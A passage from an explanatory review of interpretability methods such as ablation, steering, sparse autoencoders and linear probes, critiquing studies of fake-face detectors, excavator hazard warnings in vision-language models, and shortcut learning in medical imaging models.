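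An unnatural activation can give a convincing but false result. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is above zero, so it is inactive for all four activations. If a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network's classification changes to A, but only because the hidden unit has switched on. The experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that never operates on natural inputs.

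Not every unnatural activation caused by an edit matters. If the next layer ignores the unusual part, the edit is harmless for most claims about the output. Ablating a latent is also a fairly mild edit because most latents are zero on most images, though it may still produce an unusual combination, such as a face with a visible seam and no colour jump. Patching from a real image with a similar face and avoiding values that the latent never takes naturally reduce the risk further. Steering carries the greatest risk, since Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

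Software can also flag suspicious edits. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one, adjusting for the spread and correlations of natural activations. By default it flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged edit as a probable artefact if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. A fixed cut-off can flag ordinary activations, because typical distances grow with the number of dimensions and would be around 28 for activations with 768 numbers. Auditors can avoid this by comparing edited activations with unedited ones from new images.

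Grant and colleagues show that an edit can look harmless in one context but change the model's answer in another, so an auditor should repeat each edit on varied images.

### Models may compensate for an ablation

Ablation may also underestimate what a component does, because the rest of the network can compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this in language models. After an ablation, later layers changed their contributions, which partly restored the output. At layer 23 of 32, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in how those contributions changed. The ablations still affected the output, but much less than they would have without the compensation.

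Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components always push against the signal and stop when an ablation removes it, so the model isn't rerouting anything. Suppose a latent adds 3 to the score and a later component, responding to it, subtracts 1. Removing the latent lowers the score by 2, and the later component's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The component is following the same rule as before, even though the rise looks like a repair.

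To test this, they varied the signal gradually in four language models that judged statements true or false. The dose λ is 1 for the normal activation, 0 halfway between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 at the counterpart's value. If a component waits for a failure before it switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it follows a fixed rule, its contribution E should change steadily:

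E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative γ means the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 directions the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

That is good evidence against emergency rerouting in these models, but the researchers chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, and nobody has shown that vision detectors behave the same way. The reply also leaves the problem of redundancy. In the forged portrait, the detector still flags the face after the soft edge is gone because the colour jump remains, even though no component has changed its behaviour.

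Ordinary ablation sets a latent to zero, which can be a different dose for different pairs of images. Suppose a blur latent is 3 on a forged portrait and 1 on a copy with a sharpened edge. Patching in the copy's value gives a dose of −1, but setting the latent to zero gives −2, twice as far past the midpoint. An auditor with counterfactual pairs can avoid this problem by moving the latent between its two observed values in several steps and reporting the score at each one, both for single latents and for groups of latents that might substitute for each other.

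## Two detection studies compared: fake faces and excavator warnings

Most of the experiments described so far used animals, household objects or puzzles. Two studies looked for features in models doing safety-critical detection and reached opposite results. Sahoo and Junkin report that a fake-face detector has a few hundred latents that track visible faults in forged faces. Zhou found that a vision-language model represents whether a worker is near an excavator, but could not find a single latent that does. This is a separate study from Zhou's puzzle study in the previous section. The fake-face and excavator studies also differ greatly in how many other explanations they ruled out.

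### An autoencoder trained on 500 faces

Sahoo and Junkin built their detector by adding a classification head to the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, an open vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. They used 250 real and 250 fake faces from a public collection called 140k Real and Fake Faces. They describe the model as fine-tuned "lightly, if at all" and report that it classified its training images almost perfectly. They give no accuracy on new images, so the error rates of the detector they explain are unknown.

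Sahoo and Junkin trained a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty on each of five layers. They joined the vectors of all the patches in an image into one long input. Sparse autoencoders usually have more latents than input values, but these had one-eighth as many, up to a limit of 16,384. An autoencoder that reaches this limit has to reconstruct at least 131,072 values per image.

Such a dictionary is small for the layer but very large for the amount of data, with about 33 latents for each of the 500 training images. It could give every face its own latent and reconstruct all of them perfectly. The study reports an error below 5% on held-out images, but it also reports training on all 500 faces and doesn't explain where the held-out images came from.

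The latents aren't very sparse either. The share active on a typical image is 5–15% according to one passage and about 21% according to the appendix. The higher figure would mean more than 3,000 active latents for a single face.

### Latents that follow artificial defects

To find out what the latents respond to, Sahoo and Junkin took ten faces, five real and five fake, and added four kinds of defect to them:

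- a geometric warp, which distorts the shape of the face
- inconsistent lighting between the face and the background
- blur around the boundary of the face
- a colour mismatch between the face and the surrounding skin

They applied each defect at eight strengths, starting at zero, and calculated the correlation between each latent's activation and the strength. A few hundred of the 16,384 latents had an absolute correlation above 0.5. The average absolute correlation was 0.117, and more than 80% of latents were below 0.2. One latent seemed to detect warping. Another, which seemed to detect blur, weighted smooth patterns positively and fine detail negatively.

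Some latents will pass 0.5 by chance, and more will do so when each correlation rests on fewer independent observations. Ten faces at eight strengths give 80 images but fewer than 80 independent observations, because copies of the same face resemble each other and the same edit may shift all ten faces together. The table shows how much this matters for latents unrelated to the defect.

| Assumption | Chance that one latent passes 0.5 | Latents expected to pass |
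|---|---|---|
| 80 independent images | about 2 in a million | almost none |
| Only the eight strengths are independent | 21% | about 3,400 |
| The same, counting only latents that ever activate | 21% | about 340 to 1,020 |

The last row uses the study's figure that only 10–30% of latents activated on any image. That row's range includes "a few hundred", so under that assumption the result is about what chance would produce. The true number of independent observations is probably between 8 and 80, but the study doesn't give enough detail to narrow that range.

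Sahoo and Junkin report that 70–90% of latents never activate, and a latent that never activates has no correlation with anything. This also weakens their conclusion that information about defects is concentrated in a narrow subset of latents, which they base on the low correlations of most latents.

A gradual edit can make some latents rise or fall steadily even in an untrained network, so chance isn't the only alternative explanation. Repeating the series on an untrained copy, or with a harmless edit such as slowly shifting the crop, would show how many latents do this.

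### Is "boundary blur" a sound explanation?

Of the four claims behind an explanation, the study provides the most evidence on meaning. Adding defects to real faces also began to activate the relevant units, which suggests that the units respond to the defects themselves rather than to fakeness in general. But the study doesn't report whether a latent for boundary blur responds, as it should, more to blur at the boundary than to the other three defects or to blur elsewhere. It does compare fakes with strong defects to real faces without any, but those faces differ both in whether they are fake and in whether they have defects.

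Sahoo and Junkin trained each autoencoder only once, so their study doesn't show whether the latents are stable across training runs. With so few images, a second run might well produce different latents, as happened with some of Li's vision autoencoders, which were trained on eight times as many images.

Their evidence that the detector uses the latents comes from steering. Adding the selected directions raised the detector's accuracy, most at a strength of about 1.5, and subtracting them lowered it. Sahoo and Junkin conclude that the latents contribute causally to the verdict of "fake". But they report no tests with random directions of the same length and no comparison with moving the threshold. If the threshold was set too high, almost anything that pushed scores towards "fake" would raise accuracy. It is also unclear how steering could improve a detector that was already almost perfect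 on its training images.

Two studies of language models ran such controls. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares steering along a latent with steering along random directions of the same length, using five directions over a range of strengths and 50 at the main setting. It also steers along an unrelated latent. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the best learned intervention beat the strongest control by 2.44% of the improvement that an idealised intervention achieved. This was below the 5% threshold set in advance, so it did not count as a success.

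Sahoo and Junkin also intervened on whole layers and measured how far the output moved. The effect was about 50 in the first block and 13 in the last, and they infer that the early layers carry most of the forensic signal. But a disturbance in the first block passes through every later block and has more chances to grow, so this result also needs to be compared with the effect of a random disturbance of the same size.

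The study is weakest on transfer. It tests no unseen forgery method, and its four artificial defects may not match the fakes in its own data. Both *AI-Powered Deepfake Detection Using CNN and Vision Transformer Architectures* (2026) and *Swin Meets EfficientNet* (2026) describe the 70,000 fakes in this collection as the output of StyleGAN, which generates a complete portrait. The defects imitate a bad face swap, in which software blends a synthetic face into an existing picture, but a StyleGAN portrait has no seam from blending. The detector could therefore have a good latent for boundary blur without relying on it to recognise the fakes it was trained on.

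Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge several of these limits: the small dataset, the simulated defects, the single architecture and the information the autoencoder loses. They add that they did not study deliberate attacks or faults that appear over time in a video, and that a gap remains between mathematical latents and explanations people can understand. They fairly describe the work as a first step, since it offers candidate latents but doesn't yet justify telling a moderator that a face was flagged because of its blurred boundary.

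### Concepts that miss one kind of forgery

In a later study, *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) tested their explanations more directly. They analysed a convolutional detector trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos. Their method learns a set of concepts, each with one direction for detecting it and another for how the network encodes it in the activation. They chose 16 concepts and named them after parts of the face, such as "fake-mouth" and "real-nose".

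In one test, Vanian and colleagues gave one image the concept strengths of another and checked whether the detector's verdict changed to match. It matched in 87.34% of cases. But about 78% of the images are fake, so if they drew the pairs at random and the detector was mostly right, the two verdicts would agree about two-thirds of the time before any edit. The activations at this layer also vary mainly along about 25 dimensions, so copying 16 concepts changes a large part of the activation. In another test, editing selected concepts corrected 99.8% of misclassified images. The study doesn't report a comparison with random directions for either test.

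The fake-face study's most useful result for an auditor is a table showing, for each forgery method, the share of test images in which each concept was present.

| Concept | Real | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures | DeepFakes | Face2Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake-mouth | 13.0% | 31.5% | 14.9% | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| fake-skin | 3.4% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 66.4% | 75.6% |
| fake-nose | 1.1% | 60.5% | 3.1% | 91.4% | 10.9% |
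| real-nose | 91.8% | 14.3% | 83.5% | 5.4% | 3.9% |

These concepts barely distinguish NeuralTextures forgeries from real faces. If the detector still catches these forgeries, the concepts don't explain how. If it misses them, the concepts mainly explain how it catches other forgeries. The detector was trained on all four forgery methods, so its results on a new method could be even harder to explain. Vanian and colleagues expect that their concepts won't carry over to other detectors or datasets.

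Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ also seem to have learned a shortcut that no list of facial regions would reveal. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) compares real footage of the same person speaking and not speaking. Nearly all of the leading detectors tested gave higher fake scores when the mouth moved less, and the bias was strongest in models that use motion over time. Opening the lips without moving them didn't lower the scores, so the cue is motion rather than an open mouth. The study identifies a plausible source in the training data, where manipulated faces tend to move their mouths less. It found the shortcut by comparing videos that differ in little except the suspected cue, without examining the network's internals.

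### The same worker, near and far

Zhou used the same kind of comparison, starting from a known error. Vision-language models often warn that an excavator may strike a worker who is standing well clear of it. This error has three possible causes, each needing a different repair: the model might fail to detect the worker or the machine, it might detect both but not represent the distance between them, or it might represent the distance but still answer HAZARD because workers and excavators together usually suggest danger.

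To separate them, Zhou started from 723 photographs showing both a worker and an excavator and edited them in four steps:

1. Locate the worker and the excavator, and cut out the worker.
2. Remove every worker from the photograph and fill the gaps with plausible ground or machinery.
3. Paste the same cut-out near the excavator in one copy and far from it in another, at about the same height in the picture.
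4. Check by eye that each pair has one complete worker, clean editing and plausible positions.

Distance here means the number of pixels between the centres of the worker and the excavator, divided by the square root of the area of the box around the excavator. Under the main rule, a near worker has a distance of 0.35 to 1.10, and a far worker has a distance of at least 1.40. If the box covers 40,000 pixels, the divisor is 200, so a near worker's centre is 70 to 220 pixels from the excavator's centre and a far worker's is at least 280 pixels away. The third version of each scene is the cleaned photograph, which has no worker.

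Automatic editing produced 500 pairs, but only 80 passed inspection. Zhou rejected 315 because the worker was too small to identify. Pasting those workers again at a larger size produced 303 new pairs, of which 271 passed. That makes 351 usable pairs, but the study reports 355 throughout and doesn't account for the other four. The discrepancy hardly affects the results, since four pairs can change a percentage by only about one point. A bigger concern is that about three-quarters of the pairs contain an enlarged worker, who may look out of proportion to the machine.

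### An offset larger than the effect of distance

Zhou tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, and divided each model's score into three parts:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 0 for a far worker and 1 for a near one. The offset b is the average score of far scenes, the relation shift Δ is the average rise in score when the worker moves near, and ε is each image's residual. The InternVL score uses only the first token of each answer, so it is similar but not identical to log-odds.

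| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Near scenes flagged | 84.5% | 100% |
| Far scenes flagged | 74.1% | 100% |
| Near scene scored higher than its far partner | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| Offset b | 0.68 | 8.03 |
| Relation shift Δ | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| b/Δ | 1.1 | 7.8 |

Qwen gives an average far scene a score of 0.68, which makes HAZARD about twice as probable as SAFE. Moving the worker near raises the score to 1.30, which makes HAZARD 3.7 times as probable. The score rises as it should, but it should be below zero for far scenes. Qwen classified both images correctly in only 47 of the 355 pairs and answered HAZARD for both in 253. Even in the quarter of far scenes with the most distant workers, it flagged 66% as HAZARD.

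Much of the offset comes from the mere presence of a worker, as the scenes without one show. Qwen's average score was −0.79 with no worker, 0.69 with a far one and 1.31 with a near one. Adding a far worker raised the score by 1.48, which is 2.4 times as much as moving the worker into danger. For InternVL the ratio was 3.2. Zhou concludes that the false alarms come from the worker and excavator appearing together.

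This is good evidence that adding the cut-out has a larger effect than moving it. Zhou argues that editing can't explain the difference because all three versions went through the same process. But the version without a worker has no pasted object. Pasting a barrel in the far position would show how much of the increase comes from the worker.

The unedited photographs also fit the conclusion less well than Zhou suggests. Qwen flagged 34% of photographs with only an excavator, 48% with a distant worker and 98% with a near one. In these photographs, nearness seems to matter more than the presence of a worker. But the scenes were different, and the distant workers were chosen for being especially far away, so this comparison is less clean than the one between edited photographs.

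"Co-occurrence" describes only part of the problem with InternVL. It flagged every edited scene without a worker, and 52% of natural photographs that showed a worker but no excavator. It may be biased towards the word HAZARD when given this prompt. Qwen showed a similar tendency, as it output HAZARD for every far scene when Zhou blanked out all the words describing the task. Every main analysis used the same prompt, so swapping the answer words or reversing the question would be a useful check.

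The offset explains why Qwen answers HAZARD so often. Moving the threshold would easily correct a constant offset, but it can't fully fix the problem because ε varies between scenes, and some scenes score high wherever the worker stands. Qwen ranked the near image above the far one in 78.6% of pairs from the same scene, but its AUROC across scenes was only 0.681.

### A relation that probes can read and latents miss

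Linear probes clearly showed that the models had the necessary information. In Qwen, probes detected workers and excavators almost perfectly. A probe for near versus far reached an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 21 of the language model, and the equivalent probe for InternVL reached 0.91. Zhou kept both images of a pair in the same group, so no test scene appeared in the probe's training data. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, the probes detected both the worker and the excavator and correctly classified the worker as far away.

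Qwen's direct answers were less reliable than the probes. It confirmed that an excavator was present in 98% of images, but confirmed a worker in only 62% of all images and 55% of far scenes. It flagged about three-quarters of the far scenes, so in at least a fifth of all far scenes it warned of danger to a worker whose presence it didn't confirm when asked.

The label "near or far" may also overstate what the relation probe detects. Zhou usually placed the far worker at the most distant position available, which is probably often near the edge of the picture, so the probe could learn where the worker stands in the frame instead of how far away the excavator is. Keeping both workers at a similar height in the picture rules out vertical position as the cue, but not horizontal position. Pairs with the excavator at one side and the far worker in the middle would separate distance from horizontal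 position.

The sparse autoencoders did much worse on the near-versus-far relation. Zhou trained TopK autoencoders, with 32 latents active at a time, on activations from about 45,000 images. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.857 for workers and 0.826 for excavators, but only 0.548 for near versus far, barely better than guessing. Zhou infers that many units jointly encode the relation.

That is plausible, but the dictionary might also have missed the relation. About three-quarters of the images collected for the autoencoders were everyday photographs, and the reconstructions left out 16–21% of the variation in the activations. The comparison also favours the probe, which combines every number in the activation, while each latent is tested alone. Running the probe on the reconstructions would show whether the dictionary had kept the relation. If the AUROC stayed near 0.82, small groups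 of latents would be worth testing next.

Either way, someone who searched this dictionary for a latent labelled "worker far from excavator" would have found nothing, and might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't represent distance.

### Interventions that failed

Zhou then looked for a component that caused the false alarms. The results below are for Qwen, on pairs that were not used to choose the intervention. At the lower image resolution used in this experiment, Qwen's baseline specificity was 0.217 and its baseline sensitivity was 0.856.

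| Intervention | Change in specificity | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steering against a "false alarm" direction | +0.003 | −0.006 |
| Removing eight attention heads, first search | +0.149 | −0.101 |
| Removing eight attention heads, revised search | −0.056 | +0.039 |
| 101 tests on single neurons | −0.048 to +0.051 | −0.025 to +0.031 |

Attention heads are the units that move information between positions. Removing those found by the first search cleared 15 percentage points more of the far scenes, but it lowered near and far scores by almost the same amount. Moving the threshold gave the same trade-off. The revised search excluded heads linked to the relation or to the answer in general, and its result was worse than making no attempt to reduce false alarms.

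In a different intervention, Zhou exchanged the activations at the last position of the prompt between the near and far images of a pair. At layer 26, this reversed the difference between their scores. The result confirms that the information that decides the answer is present at that position by layer 26, but it doesn't show how the model computed it.

A responsible component may still exist despite these failures. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking the direct route from image to answer had almost no effect on accuracy, because models could send the information through the text tokens instead. Removing eight heads may fail for the same reason. Zhou considers the results consistent with both redundancy and an offset spread across the network.

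*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) supports the broader finding that a model can represent position without using it. Wang and Xu asked ten vision-language models which quarter of an image contained an object. They took the difference between the average activations for two quarters and added a multiple of it at the word for the object. They measured how much more often this switched the answer to the new quarter than adding a random vector of the same length did.

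The effect was near zero in the first eight layers of every model, even though the information used to derive the direction was already present there. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect peaked at about 16 percentage points at layer 16. So an intervention on the right information can fail because it is applied in too early a layer.

Wang and Xu found that the effect also depends on the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the immediate effect to almost nothing in eight of the ten models, but not in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Asking the model to describe where it saw the object kept the effect in all ten. A similar instruction might help a hazard detector use the distance it has represented.

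### A correction gated by the relation probe

One correction in Zhou's study did better than moving the threshold. It steers the activation away from HAZARD only when the relation probe gives less than a 25% chance that the worker is near.

Suppose a far worker gets a hazard score of 1.2 and a near worker in another scene gets 1.0. No threshold can flag the near worker without also flagging the far one. But if the probe identifies the first worker as far away and the correction subtracts 1.5, the scores become −0.3 and 1.0, and a threshold between them classifies both workers correctly.

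At the stronger of the two settings reported in detail, the gated correction gave Qwen a specificity of 0.58 and a sensitivity of 0.78. Moving the threshold to reach the same sensitivity gave a specificity of only 0.36. Applying the same steering to every image, without the gate, was little or no better than moving the threshold. No setting changed any of InternVL's answers, because the offset of about eight was too large for the doses tested.

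The gain shows that Qwen's activations contain useful information that isn't reflected in its answers. It is weaker evidence about the steering direction, because the probe is a separate classifier trained on labelled near and far scenes, while moving a threshold adjusts only one number. A fairer control would leave the activations unchanged and subtract a fixed amount from the score whenever the probe indicates a far worker. On these edited scenes, an engineer would do better to use the probe alone as the detector, since its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.75, compared with 0.675 for gated steering and 0.648 for the best threshold.

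### Back to unedited photographs

The relation probe's advantage disappeared on natural images. Zhou collected 70 photographs in which human annotators had judged a worker to be inside an excavator's operating radius, and 70 with both a worker and an excavator but no violation. Qwen flagged 65 of the violations but cleared only 8 of the compliant scenes, and its AUROC was 0.557. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 on the edited pairs to 0.52 on these photographs.

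Zhou attributes the fall to the difference between edited and natural scenes. The edited scenes had a single upright worker, while the natural ones had several workers, varied viewpoints and partly hidden people. People also labelled the natural scenes by judging the machine's reach instead of using distance in the picture. But the probe could just as well have failed because it had learned the worker's position in the frame. In both cases, the gate would open about as often for safe workers as for workers in danger, so the gated correction would have almost no useful signal.

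Another probe seemed to transfer better. It used the first layer of the language model to judge whether a scene looked hazardous, and reached 0.793 on the same photographs. However, its training set included 50 photographs of violations from this collection, and the test contained all 70 violations in the collection. The probe had therefore probably trained on most of the violations in the test, which makes 0.793 hard to interpret.

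The natural test is still the most valuable part of the study for anyone considering its correction. Without it, a specificity of 0.58 would have looked like progress towards a usable detector. The same photographs also show the original problem clearly because every compliant scene contains both objects, whereas a test set with many empty sites would have hidden the false alarms.

### What each design can establish

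The table compares the blur latent with the relation probe because Zhou found no latent to test.

| Claim | Blur latent, Sahoo and Junkin | Relation probe, Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | One training run | Tested on scenes left out of training, in five groups |
| Meaning | Correlation with edits to ten faces | One worker moved within each scene, but place in the frame may be the cue |
| Use | Steering without a random direction | Answers follow the relation weakly, and nobody removed the probe's direction to test its role |
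| Transfer | Not tested | Tested, and failed |

Zhou's edited scenes support a causal claim about inputs. In these pictures, adding the worker raised the hazard score more than moving the worker did, and this result doesn't depend on the study's probes or autoencoders. According to the internal analysis, the activations also contain information that could improve the answers. The analysis doesn't identify the features or components that produce the offset, so "flagged because a worker and an excavator appear together" describes the model's behaviour, not its mechanism.

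Sahoo and Junkin's design can identify latents to test further. It can't yet establish that the detector uses blur at all, because their geometric measures leave out the detector's output and their steering lacks controls. Their edited faces do have an advantage over Zhou's pairs of near and far images, which give only two points. With eight edit strengths, they can show whether a response grows steadily, levels off or appears suddenly.

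The autoencoders differ in size, data and sparsity, and Sahoo and Junkin didn't require their latents to pass a held-out test like the one on which Zhou's best relation latent scored 0.548. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that fake-face detectors have tidy features and hazard detectors don't. The two results would be easier to compare if Sahoo and Junkin had picked the best blur latent on some faces and measured it on others.

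Much of the missing evidence about blur would also take little work to collect. Sahoo and Junkin could run the detector on the edited faces they already have and plot its fake score against the strength of the blur. If the score for genuine faces stayed flat, the detector would not be relying on boundary blur in those faces, even if a latent tracked the blur closely. If the score rose, they could then hold the latent at its original value while increasing the blur and measure how much of the rise disappeared.

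## Medical imaging: shortcuts, and clinicians who see explanations

Zhou's relation probe worked on edited scenes but failed on ordinary photographs. Medical models often fail similarly when used at a new hospital, and researchers have traced some of these failures to particular shortcuts. Researchers have also tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong.

### Recognising the source instead of the disease

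In 2020, several teams published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and concluded that shortcuts accounted for most of the networks' performance (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021).

The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from 112,120 images from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, which DeGrave and colleagues call worst-case confounding. When they tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although the Spanish positives and negatives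 came from the same region.

Neither the network's complexity nor the way the Spanish X-rays were labeled explained the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, and the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them.

To find the cues, the researchers made heat maps with a variant of Integrated Gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, image corners and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. They then trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it often changed the markers and image borders too.

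The best evidence about the markers comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on heat maps. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one COVID-19-positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the log-odds more. The positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63, more than after any random swap.

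Testing a model at another hospital may not expose every shortcut. The researchers found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can use it at both, and its external score will overstate how well it recognises the disease.

DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that the networks were reconstructions because most teams had published instructions rather than trained models. DeGrave also thought that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

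Later work has automated part of the search. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers, called detectives, that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive cases from its negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of these, BIMCV, comes from the same Valencian image bank as DeGrave's Spanish positives. A dataset without a shortcut can therefore gain one when someone combines it with images from elsewhere.

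A model can outperform radiologists and still rely on a shortcut. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence*, a model flagged 17 of 38 X-rays that the original radiologist had marked as normal, all from patients with a positive laboratory test. The model may have detected early signs that people miss, but it could also have produced this result by relying on how patients were positioned.

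### Sparse features in medical models

Early medical work used sparse autoencoders for purposes other than exposing shortcuts such as the side markers. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) used their latents to write chest X-ray reports, with labels that a language model had condensed from radiologists' reports.

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) examines a model of mammograms, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examines one that drafts chest X-ray reports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) covers general medical image models. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) examines steering in models that write X-ray reports. *EXPOSE* (Witte,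 Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) and *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) concern prostate tissue.

| Study | Model and data | Basis for the labels | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakka | Mammo-CLIP; about 20,000 mammograms | Comparison with annotated boxes | Removing or keeping groups of latents |
| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2; about 158,000 chest X-ray studies | GPT-4o, from text only | Steering |
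| Wesp and colleagues | Medical image foundation models | A language model | Keeping only 10 latents, which recovered up to 87.8% of performance |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Three report-writing models; 3,000 X-ray studies | Effect on automatically counted errors | Suppressing and boosting latents |
| Witte and colleagues | H0-mini; 24,588 prostate tissue images | Example images with high activation | Removing scanner-related latents before training a classifier |
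| Zafeiriou and colleagues | UNI2-h; prostate biopsies and tissue cores | Outlines by three pathologists per core | Removal, compared with 20 random removals |

Only the last study based its labels on specialists' annotations of the structures named in them. Bouzid and colleagues doubted that GPT-4o could read X-rays reliably, so they showed it only text. Its labels predicted activation well for 1.8% of the 16,384 latents (F1 above 0.75) and no better than guessing for 46%. One of the best-labelled latents responded to the word "however" in reports. They also kept only one of the 1,369 activations that the model computes for each image, so their dictionary would be poorly suited to finding a cue like a side marker.

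Nakka compared latents with boxes drawn around suspicious calcifications and masses. In example images, seven of the top ten calcification latents were active inside the box, while the mass latents matched poorly. These examples alone would have given the wrong impression, because the mass latents did better over the whole test, with a mean average precision of 0.17 compared with 0.11 for calcifications.

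Another highly ranked latent was active on the background, whether or not a mammogram contained calcifications. Nakka concludes that the classifier partly relies on background. But a latent that is equally active in both classes may have little effect on the classifier's output, and removing it alone would test this. Removing the top latents as a group sharply lowered the AUROC, but removing other latents that were just as active might have done the same.

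Some medical papers use causal language too freely. *Mammo-FM* (2025) ranks latents by Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, and calls the result a "causal ordering". Bilodeau and colleagues' results on SHAP are a reason for caution about that claim. *SCALE* (2026), which studies explanations of cancer slides, is more careful and treats each latent as a "candidate" concept.

### Fewer missed findings, more false ones

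Steering models that write medical reports has had mixed results. Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 with well-labelled latents and used a language model to compare the reports before and after. Each latent changed its own concept and nothing else in at most 11.3% of reports. When they strengthened a latent for notifying someone of findings by telephone, mentions of a collapsed lung and fluid around the left lung also appeared in one report.

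Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose latents by their effects instead of their labels. They switched off each candidate in turn, counted the errors in 100 validation reports, and then suppressed the harmful latents and doubled the helpful ones. For RadVLM, one of their three models, this raised the main quality score, GREEN, from 27.7% to 28.8%. Across 3,314 test images, the changes in errors were:

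| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The GREEN score can rise while errors increase because it divides the number of correct findings by the total number of correct findings and errors. A report with two correct findings and four errors scores 2/6, or 0.33. If steering recovers one missed finding but adds two false ones, the report has three correct findings and five errors, and scores 3/8, or 0.38.

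Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and attribute it to reports being more complete and repeating some phrases. Whether the trade-off helps patients depends on the relative harm of the two types of error, as with any change of threshold. On a second collection of X-rays, the total number of errors fell by 713, so the trade-off may vary between hospitals. A language model counted all these errors, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say the method is not validated for clinical decisions.

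### Latents that pathologists helped to name

Zafeiriou and colleagues provide the best medical evidence for named latents. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands, from Gleason pattern 3 to the more aggressive pattern 5. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on biopsies, then trained it further so that some latents matched structures outlined by pathologists. This gave 69 named latents. A separate network used all 2,048 latents to grade the tissue.

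Removing the named latents for a pattern eliminated 49% to 98% of that pattern's predictions. Each removal had a larger effect than any of 20 removals of random latents matched for number and activity. The grading network therefore uses the named latents, although in the weakest case about half the predictions remained without them. A stricter control would remove unnamed latents that respond to tumours, since some of the random ones may respond only to healthy tissue.

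In the same study, five of the six maps of named structures stayed accurate across training runs, including runs with new autoencoders. In biopsies from another hospital, the map for cribriform glands, which are associated with worse outcomes, had an AUROC of 0.849. However, like the results for Kravets and colleagues' VISTA, these results apply to a model built around its explanation, not to one already in service.

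Witte and colleagues used latents to look for a shortcut directly. They trained a classifier on 8,141 matched pairs to tell which of two scanning procedures had produced an image. They then removed the latents that classifier relied on most and trained a new one to predict whether prostate cancer would return. Removing the latents improved performance on images from other procedures.

The matched pairs let the researchers separate the effect of the scanning procedure from that of the disease. The same method would fail on DeGrave's first dataset, where all the positives came from one source and all the negatives from another. A classifier for the source would also classify COVID-19, so removing the latents it uses could remove the signs of disease along with the side markers.

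### Clinicians with a biased model

An accurate explanation helps a clinician only if it leads to a better decision. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants saw descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

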